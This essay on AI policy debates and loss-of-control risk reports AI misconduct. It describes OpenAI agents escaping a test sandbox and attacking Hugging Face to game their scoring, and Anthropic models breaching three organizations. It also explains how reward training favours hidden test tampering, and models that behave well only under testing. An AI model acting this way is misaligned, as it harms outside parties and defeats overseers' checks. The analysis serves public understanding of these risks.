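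Researchers saw this problem before Amodei's essay. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes several ways for developers to pause when a model turns out to be dangerous. It names antitrust law as a major obstacle, but in one version a new law would require each company to test its models and pause if they fail. Competitors would then be obeying a rule instead of making a deal, so they would have much less need for an antitrust waiver. Amodei says he prefers regulation anyway, which makes the waiver the easiest part of his plan to give up.

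### Who would check the companies

The American Conservative also objects to the evaluators. It says METR, which claims to take no money from AI companies, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

If the magazine is right about the funding, METR has a conflict of interest that it should disclose, but the conflict is indirect because Anthropic cannot cut METR's budget after a bad report. The magazine also says that Anthropic hired Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That arrangement is more troubling because a firm that receives $200 million a year from a client has a strong reason to keep the client happy, even if nobody at either company mentions it.

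Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not affect the evaluators' independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. That condition would be hard to enforce. The government could instead charge every developer a fee and choose the evaluators itself.

Evaluators also need someone to act on what they find. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can make AI more dangerous, but he sees that as a reason not to let the industry police itself. Sacks would presumably like the government to do less, so he and Karpf reject the same plan for opposite reasons.

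Some proposals in Congress would address Karpf's criticism. The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Department license independent evaluators and let the commerce secretary restrict a company's development work if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

### Who pays for an audit

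Townhall's *What’s Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026) argues that rules create fixed costs which giants can absorb but "three guys in a garage" cannot. Imagine that the law requires a safety audit that costs $5 million a year regardless of a company's size:

| Annual revenue | Share spent on the audit | Share if firms below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0% |
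| $400 million | 1.25% | 0% |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without an exemption, the audit would probably put the smallest company out of business. The exemption prevents that, but the medium-sized company, with $600 million in revenue, still pays 83 times as large a share of its revenue as the giant does. It may also be the giant's most serious competitor.

The threshold can also discourage companies just below it from growing. Suppose a company has $495 million in revenue and makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. If it sells $10 million more, it earns another $2 million but has to pay $5 million for the audit. It needs $25 million in extra sales to break even. It might turn customers away for a while, or sell itself to a larger company that already pays for audits, leaving the market with one fewer competitor. Lawmakers could reduce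 this effect by phasing in the cost as revenue grows.

Real laws use the same figure. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have revenue above $500 million. Affiliated companies' revenue counts toward the total, so a developer can't avoid these duties by splitting itself in two. New York amended its RAISE Act to use a similar revenue threshold. Illinois also has a frontier model law, and a federal draft from June 2026 appears to draw on all three, as Hendrix (2026) notes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. That draft also sets the threshold at $500 million, which would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft's safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which would place the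 lightest duties on companies that only use other developers' AI tools.

These thresholds largely resolve the complaint about three people in a garage, who would not have $500 million in revenue and couldn't afford to train a frontier model. California's law requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor, so compliance probably costs less than in the example.

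A threshold based only on revenue would exempt a laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no customers, even though it could build a dangerous model. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would close this gap by covering developers that train with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. But Anthropic also wants to eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on what a model can do, because it expects dangerous models to become cheaper to train. If lawmakers then dropped the revenue test as well, much smaller companies would need audits, and critics have more reason to worry about that future change than about the current rules.

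Large companies can also benefit from a law that is too weak. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and only with a federal judge's approval. The bill would also override some state laws on AI risk. A company that feared strict rules in several states might welcome a single federal rule that the government could seldom use.

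Smaller firms would also benefit from a single rule, because they can't afford to follow many different ones. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei opposed any broad override of state law, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The final wording of the bill will be better evidence of what Anthropic wants than either essay.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can modify it or run it on their own computers. Companies that sell access to closed models have to compete with these models, which customers can download for free. In Stigler's terms, open-weight models are a substitute that established companies would like the government to restrain, and a writer in The American Conservative wonders whether they are the real target.

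The attack on Hugging Face gave these critics a good example. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Claude, Claude refused because of its restrictions on cybersecurity work, so the company used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. A law that had kept such models off the market would have left Hugging Face worse off in this case.

Amodei has rejected a ban on open-weight models and called for testing them, according to headlines collected in The AI Daily Brief. Even a testing rule that applied equally to all models could burden open-weight ones more. If a tester finds a serious flaw in a closed model, the company can fix it on its own servers or switch the model off. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a cautious regulator would demand more before its release. The extra caution might be justified, but it would also benefit closed-model companies.

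It is less clear that American rules would protect American AI companies from their cheapest competitors. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which American auditors cannot easily inspect. Rules that slowed only American developers would help these rivals catch up. This may be one reason Amodei combines pacing with restrictions on chips and copying, though he would have the same reason if he were worried only about a Chinese lead.

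### Liability and Baker's charge

Dean Baker suspects that AI companies want protection from lawsuits. In *The Big Whine* (The National Memo, September 2026), he compares Musk, Altman and Amodei to the owners of a fertilizer company who announce that their product causes cancer and then keep making it. He argues that if the three men believed their own warnings, they would shut their companies down. He thinks they are more worried about smaller disasters, such as an AI system destroying a bank's records or taking over a city's traffic lights, because the lawsuits would bankrupt the company responsible.

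Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has argued that a pause by one laboratory would only "change who the front-runner is". If ten companies sold the same toxic fertilizer, closing one of them would mostly help the other nine. The argument is a fair reply to Baker's question about closing down, but it doesn't justify every risk a company takes while it stays open.

Baker's charge about liability is weaker. He writes that the companies "presumably" want protection from lawsuits, but he cites no request for it. Townhall makes the same accusation and also cites no proposal. Erickson complains that Amodei never mentions product liability in his essay, but that means Amodei does not request an exemption there either.

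Schonander and MacCarthy explain in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (2026) that existing law gives AI companies no special immunity. Section 230, which shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post, probably doesn't cover text that a company's own model generates. People have already sued AI companies for defamation and wrongful death, and one case has been settled. Congress would therefore have to pass a law to shelter the companies, and critics could point to the clause that did so. According to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the Senate was discussing something closer to the opposite, a duty to take reasonable precautions. A company that met this duty might still cite its compliance as a defense in court.

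Baker also predicted that regulation would bring "a heaping dose of subsidies". He offered no evidence for that either, though AI companies already have government contracts.

Erickson would rather make companies pay for the harm they cause than for audits. Liability treats small companies more fairly. If a start-up's model has one chance in 1,000 of causing $10 million in damage this year, the expected cost is $10,000, far less than a $5 million audit. A large company whose model has one chance in 100 of causing $20 billion in damage faces an expected cost of $200 million, which gives it a strong reason to make the model safer.

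But a company can't pay more than it has. If a start-up with $20 million in assets causes $1 billion in damage, its victims get at most 2 percent of what they lost, and its owners had little reason to guard against the other 98 percent. The damage from the botnet that Amodei fears would be more than most large companies could pay, and no court would be left to award damages after human extinction. Lawsuits can deter many of the accidents that Baker describes, but for the largest disasters somebody has to check the model beforehand.

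### What a slowdown costs the leaders

Defenders of the warnings point out that the leading companies would have to slow down too. Infobae complained in September that Anthropic had promised on its own only to let others monitor it, not to slow down. But by 30 November, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety, according to a post by Amodei quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

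Erickson writes that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A six-week delay would shrink Anthropic's lead over a rival that far behind by about a third, if the rival did not slow down. That is a real but modest sacrifice, and Anthropic is the only source for it. Amodei also claims in his second essay that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

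Supporting a coordinated slowdown is much weaker evidence of sacrifice than a delay that a company imposes on itself. If every company waits six weeks, the leader stays in front and loses only six weeks of progress. The company that loses most is the one in third or fourth place that was improving fastest and was about to catch up.

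## The view that the danger is real and near, whoever warns of it

People who fear a catastrophe from AI base their argument on the systems themselves, so it does not depend on whether Dario Amodei or Sam Altman is trustworthy. AI can work alone on longer and longer tasks, so people hand it more decisions. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its makers intended, and companies are racing each other, which leaves them little time to find and fix such faults. If a very capable system then resisted correction, perhaps by copying itself onto computers its makers did not control, they could not withdraw it and fix it.

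David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times that people increasingly delegate life-or-death decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

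The argument has several steps, which are worth examining separately because moderate disagreements about each one can add up to a large disagreement about the chance of disaster. Someone who gives each of four steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets a 41 percent chance of disaster. At 50 percent per step the result is 6 percent, and at 20 percent it is less than one in 600.

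### Working alone for longer

METR measures how long a task AI models can complete. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long a skilled person needs for each. They work out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they call its 50 percent time horizon. A model with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

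GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of three and a half minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

That last figure is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In March it had also corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would reach 128 hours after a year, or just over three working weeks. If it doubled every seven months, roughly the average from 2019 to 2025, it would reach only 52 hours.

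AI could become dangerous in some fields well before it is reliable enough to be useful in most offices. A hacker who fails half the time can try again, while most employers would not keep a worker who failed that often.

### AI that builds AI

The ability to complete longer tasks would matter most if AI could use it to improve AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, but only if it remained controllable, a condition *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites.

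In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Even if the figure is right, it implies a fairly small acceleration. If AI does 26 percent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, a project takes 74 percent as long as before, so research goes about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent, it would go ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration would therefore come from automating the last few things people still do.

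Those may be the hardest things to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and newer models may do better. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites itself, also proposes and tests changes to its own code, including changes that make it better at making further changes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* argues that such results do not yet demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

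*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier developers, who disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion is possible and how dangerous it would be. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 26 percent said AI could already improve itself with little human involvement, while 35 percent thought this was between 3 and 25 years away, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Since they were looking at the same systems, they almost certainly also disagree about what counts as self-improvement.

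### What training rewards

Much of the worry about goals comes from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developers adjust the model so that it repeats what it did in the high-scoring ones. The scores only approximate what the developers want.

If developers train a model on 1,000 programming tasks, 50 of which are impossible, an honest model can score at most 950. A model that solves the same 950 but also tampers with the tests for the impossible tasks will score 990 if the scoring program fails to detect the tampering on 40 of them. Training then favours cheating, although nobody wanted it.

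The developers could subtract five points for each trick they catch. The ten they catch would then lower the cheating model's total by 50 points to 940, and the honest model would score higher. But a model that cheated only on the 40 tasks where the scoring program missed the trick would still get 990. The penalty therefore favors selective cheating, which is harder to detect.

Many sceptics accept this account. An essay in Breakthrough Journal, by two writers who have spent much of their careers criticizing environmental predictions of doom, gives much the same explanation for the attack on Hugging Face. It says OpenAI's training had rewarded undetected cheating and so reinforced both the cheating and the cover-up. Daron Acemoglu largely agrees. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), he writes that companies train models to maximize things like user approval,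 engagement and test scores, and get cheating, flattery and confident wrong answers as a result.

Acemoglu calls the result "distorted intelligence". He suspects it comes from retraining one large model for many purposes. When developers push the model towards a higher score in coding or law, they may distort how it behaves elsewhere, much as a student who crams for one exam may pick up habits that hurt in another course. He admits that the models are too complex for anyone to know whether this explanation is right. He recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and separate applications for separate fields. If lawyers use a model only for legal work, distortions from its legal training should not cause wider problems.

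His remedy would reduce some dangers but not others. An AI legal assistant with no access to a company's computers could do little harm outside legal work. But a model specialized for computer security could still break into the wrong company, because its specialty includes knowing how to break into systems.

Acemoglu also writes that he sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control "if they are better trained and monitored". Coxon and Hubinger could agree, but they doubt that anyone knows how to train such systems well enough, or that companies will take the time to find out. Acemoglu himself blames hasty decisions about safety and the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. He disagrees with them mainly about whether the faults are ordinary engineering problems or will become harder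 to fix as models grow more capable.

Breakthrough Journal's writers make the more basic objection that "misalignment", the usual word for AI acting against human intentions, is incoherent. Critics call a model misaligned when it obeys a user who wants a bioweapon, and also when it disobeys a user who told it not to hack. They also argue that people share no single set of goals to align a model with, since armies build autonomous weapons to kill.

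This is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it barely weakens the argument about loss of control. A company can forbid an agent to enter other people's computers, and anyone can check whether the agent broke that rule without first settling what humanity wants.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities, the agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. The safety organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that around 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them so they could game it.

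Acemoglu quotes a passage from the log of the agents' reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Just before it is a statement that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope. Such logs are not always an accurate account of what caused a model's behaviour, but this one makes it hard to argue that the agents had simply misunderstood the limits of the test.

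This is strong evidence for the claim about training, because many copies of a model, working together, broke a limit their makers had set, and did so in pursuit of a score. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems will try to seize power or keep themselves running, because the investigators found no such aim. About 500 of the agents didn't join the attack, so even copies of similar systems didn't all behave alike.

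OpenAI could still switch off its agents, but for at least a week it did not know what they had done. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic attributed the breaches to "recklessness" in pursuing a task, and Acemoglu takes that explanation as support for his diagnosis.

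Breakthrough Journal points out that every prominent incident happened while a company was training or testing a model, and that OpenAI had deliberately turned off the safeguards it uses in commercial products. It sees no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in products on sale with reasonable safeguards. It compares the tests to test flights, in which pilots push a prototype to its limits to find where it fails.

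The comparison is only partly fair, because test pilots try to stay away from towns, and Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The fact that the trouble happened before release is also less reassuring than it sounds, because companies have their most capable models in their own laboratories first. If such a model caused a loss of control, it might do so before it had any commercial safeguards.

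### Racing and switching off

Competition makes safety work more expensive, but it doesn't force companies to skip it. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters, as cited by SMARTmania, that companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could simply stop on their own. Anthropic's six-week delay is weak evidence for this, since it shows that a leading company can slow down without its rivals, but a delay of a year or two would be a much harder test.

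The last step, a system that people cannot recall, has the least evidence behind it. Large models run in data centres, and people can cut the power. To escape for good, a system would have to copy itself elsewhere and find enough chips and electricity to keep running. People would have a chance to notice both steps, and the system would have to avoid detection for a long time.

An AI agent cannot finish its task if somebody switches it off, so training that rewards only finished tasks may favour behaviour that avoids interruption, even if the agent does not want to survive the way an animal does. This argument is still mostly theoretical, and developers can try to counter the effect by rewarding models for letting people stop them.

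People's dependence on an AI system may be a bigger obstacle to switching it off than the system escaping their control. Suppose an electricity company runs its grid with an AI system and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the system has a dangerous fault. Switching it off would cost $100 million, while the fault, if it exists, would cost the company $1 billion. The company's expected loss from leaving the system on is $50 million, so managers who think only of the company will leave it on. If the fault would also cost the public $5 billion, the total expected loss is $300 million, which is more than the cost of switching the system off, so the managers have made the wrong choice. People will face such decisions more often as they hand more work over to AI.

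### From catastrophe to extinction

Even a terrible disaster would probably leave survivors. If one killed 99 percent of a population of 8 billion, 80 million people would still be alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point in general terms. People live in many places, some depend far less than others on modern infrastructure, and survivors might adapt after institutions collapse. A process that destroyed civilization would therefore need some further way of reaching everyone who remained. (Extinction could also happen without a separate stage of collapse, for example if something killed everyone at about the same time.)

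In 2025 RAND, a research organization, tried to test such scenarios. It ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, even though such a war might kill billions. But it thought AI could plausibly cause extinction by secretly producing huge amounts of very strong greenhouse gases. Writers in Breakthrough Journal ask, reasonably, why an AI that could secretly commandeer so much industry could not also make more warheads.

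They conclude that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety and that researchers should pay more attention to plausible catastrophes in which people misuse AI. This conclusion weakens Hubinger's claim much more than the case for caution, because mass death and a permanent loss of human control would still be possible.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a related argument in response to the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. They thought that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do anything a rogue AI could, and much earlier. They also suspected that most signatories believed runaway AI was still some way off and would need a significant scientific advance. If so, they argued, problems already harming people should come first.

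The argument about rogue humans has held up well. A criminal who wants to spread a virus does not have to wait for an AI with aims of its own. But the belief attributed to the signatories looks less certain than it did in 2023. Between then and 2026, METR's time horizon rose from minutes to at least 16 hours, mostly on software tasks. In the Cybernews poll, 52 percent of researchers still thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 22 percent thought it already existed.

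Lazar and colleagues also wanted institutions that would reduce present harms and prepare for dangers nobody has yet seen. An agency that can inspect how a bank's AI system makes loan decisions would have some of the staff and legal powers it needs to inspect a frontier model.

### What researchers expect

The insiders who warn of extinction differ widely on how likely it is. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade, and Irving put it at about 50 percent without giving a date. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

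If the risk were the same every year, 10 percent over a decade would be about 1 percent a year, and 70 percent over three years would be about 33 percent a year. Williams's estimate applies only if governments and companies do nothing, but that is still a very large gap between people who know the technology well.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that broadly agrees with Coxon, interviewed Irving and Nanda as part of a series. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are overrepresented. People often join such teams because they are worried about AI, so the interviews are a poor guide to what most researchers think.

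AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran a much larger survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in December 2024 the group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading journals and conferences. About 10 percent replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026.

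In one question, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median, or middle, answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. The mean was about 18 percent, though a few very high answers can pull up a mean. Across all versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

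These figures cover permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, though people often misread them as estimates of extinction alone. A researcher who was certain humans would survive, but saw a 10 percent chance of their becoming permanently powerless, could have answered 10 percent. The main question also had no deadline, so the median isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's figure, which covers one decade.

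Critics have long suspected that worried researchers are more likely to take part in surveys on AI risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connected the previous survey with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and increasingly sees AI as an existential threat. Selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median estimate of about 50 percent before it began. AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023 gave 5 percent, though some of the gap may come from differences in wording and more than two years of AI progress.

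In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader gives good reasons to think the bias in her sample is small. The invitations did not mention risk, and in 2023 about 95 percent of people who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 percent as everyone else. People with no particular interest in the subject are unlikely to have taken part to spread alarm.

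That evidence is from 2023, when 15 percent of those invited replied, so it is a little less reassuring about the later survey. But even if every researcher who didn't reply thought the risk was zero, about 760 published researchers still put it at 10 percent or more. The bias may also run in the other direction, or there may be none, because employees of frontier developers publish less than they used to and so are probably underrepresented.

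The answers about timing depend heavily on wording. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2098. An occupation is made of tasks, so a gap of 56 years makes little sense, and the researchers who ran the survey cannot fully explain it. In the 2023 survey, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes, the gap was 69 years. Quoting only one of the two dates can make the same researchers seem to think full automation is near or far off.

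The trend is more informative than either date because AI Impacts asked almost the same questions each time. In 2016 researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task within 45 years, by 2061. By 2024 their estimate had fallen to 18 years.

About 70 percent of respondents also considered inequality a substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and similar shares said the same about authoritarian control and about dangerous groups getting powerful tools. Only 46 percent said this about powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. These results are consistent with the median of 10 percent, because a person can think a disaster fairly unlikely and still far too likely to ignore. They also show that researchers who take the danger seriously often worry about economic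 power.

They also disagree about what to do. About a third would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster than it does now, another third if it developed more slowly, and most of the rest if it kept its current pace. Support for more safety research was much wider, at 72 percent.

### What the forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurately predicting world events. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, both groups thought AI was more likely than not to cause a major harmful event by 2050. This result supports worry about serious accidents and misuse more than it supports Hubinger's view, because "major" here does not mean extinction.

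Experts and superforecasters both expect AGI much later than the companies do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. Under the institute's demanding definition, AI would have to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. A system could be dangerous long before it met that standard, for instance if it excelled at hacking but not at architecture.

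In 2022 the institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament on long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups' predictions on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and finds that they were about equally accurate overall. That gives no reason to trust one group over the other on questions about 2050, and accuracy over three years may be a poor guide to accuracy over thirty.

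Forecasters can also be too cautious. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) says that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If so, the dates above are probably too late, though systems that test well may still take years to work reliably outside the laboratory.

### Evidence that would change minds

Acemoglu's explanation is the easiest to test. Developers could train some models for a single field each and others for many fields, give them all the same impossible tasks, and count how often each group cheats. If the specialized models cheated much less, that would be good evidence for his remedy. If cheating kept increasing as models became more capable, even after developers had improved their scoring and supervision, the problem would look more like the one Coxon and Hubinger describe.

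Breakthrough Journal's writers should become more worried if a commercial product with its normal safeguards on ignored its instructions and attacked an outside company. An agent that hid from its operators to keep running would also be a much more serious sign than agents that hacked to get a better score.

Those who fear loss of control should worry less if several generations of more capable models broke fewer rules, including in ordinary use where nothing suggested a test. Good test results alone would not be enough, because a model that behaved well only when it detected a test would also pass. They should also worry less if time horizons stopped growing, or if AI did most of the work in AI research and progress still did not speed up.

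Some of this evidence will arrive within a year or two, because companies already run many of the tests. But no experiment can safely show that a system can no longer be brought back under human control. Governments will have to decide how much to spend on preventing such a loss of control while researchers still disagree about how likely it is.

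## The view that concentrated wealth and power is itself an AI danger

AI could leave most people powerless even if every machine obeys its owner. Governments and business owners have always needed large numbers of people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and people have used that need to win better pay, the vote and public schools. If machines could do the work and the fighting, whoever controlled the machines would have much less reason to share wealth and power. People who hold this view fear that AI could make inequality extreme and permanent, so they don't see inequality and AI risk as rival concerns.

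### Why governments need their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people in order to run, which gives some protection even to people who have no vote. A dictator, for example, has to keep his soldiers' families fed to keep his army. David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, wants governments to stop frontier AI development.

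States that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under authoritarian governments and became democracies about two generations later. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil money, depend less on their citizens because they need little tax from them and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to make governments less dependent on their citizens in a similar way.

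Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes that workers pay. A month-long general strike that stops those payments would cost it almost $7 billion. If AI companies later pay $90 billion of the total and workers only $10 billion, the same strike would cost less than $1 billion, and the government could wait it out.

The comparison with oil has limits. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still is one. Pensioners in rich countries no longer work or fight, yet politicians compete hard for their votes. Existing institutions can evidently protect people the state doesn't need. But the officials, soldiers and most of the taxpayers in those countries are still human, so neither example shows what would happen if few of them were.

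A government's need for soldiers and police may restrain it more than its need for tax revenue. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that treats the public badly enough risks a revolt that its own forces won't put down. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would make both refusal and revolt less of a check on the government.

Kulveit and colleagues also think that the owners themselves could lose control. A company whose directors insist on understanding every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country may face the same pressure from its rivals. Over time, this ordinary competition could lead people to hand over so many decisions that nobody, however rich, could take them back, even if each AI system did the job its owner had given it.

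### Harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different slow route to disaster. Under what she calls the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms, including disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses, gradually weaken a society until it collapses permanently after a shock that a healthier society would have survived. Most writers on the subject instead imagine a decisive event, such as a superintelligence seizing power.

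If Kasirzadeh is right, the dispute between people worried about present harms and those worried about extinction is partly a mistake. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Under Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, the harms that concern Gebru could be early stages of the disaster Hinton fears.

This is possible but hard to test. Societies also learn from damage, as when governments introduced deposit insurance after bank failures, so we can't tell from a long list of harms whether a country is getting weaker. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption is a particular problem for Kasirzadeh because chip factories and data centres need reliable electricity, banks and foreign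 trade, so a society that was falling apart might stop improving AI well before the final collapse.

### How much income could go to owners

The economic part of the argument depends on how easily machines can replace workers. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* uses hammers as an example. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so as hammers pile up, each one earns its owner less, and people who can swing one earn more. Robots that swing their own hammers are not limited by the number of human hands.

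Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *s*. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital, firms raise the amount of capital they use per worker by *s* percent. A common formula for total output, Y, treats *s* as constant:

Y = [a × K^((s−1)/s) + (1−a) × L^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

K is capital, L is labour and *a* is the weight of capital in production. If competition pays owners and workers what an extra unit of capital or labour adds to output, the division of income follows a simpler rule:

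capital's share ÷ labour's share = starting ratio × (growth in K/L)^((s−1)/s)

Suppose capital earns a third of all income and labour two thirds, a ratio of 0.5, and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold. If *s* is 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio rises tenfold to 5 and capital gets five sixths of all income. If *s* is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the ratio falls to 0.005.

| Elasticity, *s* | Total income | Wages | Owners' income | Capital's share |
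|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.5 | × 2.2 | × 0.02 | 0.5% |
| 1 | × 4.6 | × 4.6 | × 4.6 | 33% |
| 2 | × 16 | × 4 | × 40 | 83% |
| Perfect substitutes | × 34 | × 1 | × 100 | 98% |

In practice nobody would keep buying machines in the first case, because owners would lose almost all their income long before capital had grown a hundredfold.

In the table, when *s* is 2, workers receive only a sixth of all income but earn four times as much as before. They could be well off and still have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and they also describe absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. The formula doesn't cover the absolute kind, or inventions that cut wages directly by taking over workers' tasks, as Ricardo feared.

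### Trammell and Patel on inheritance

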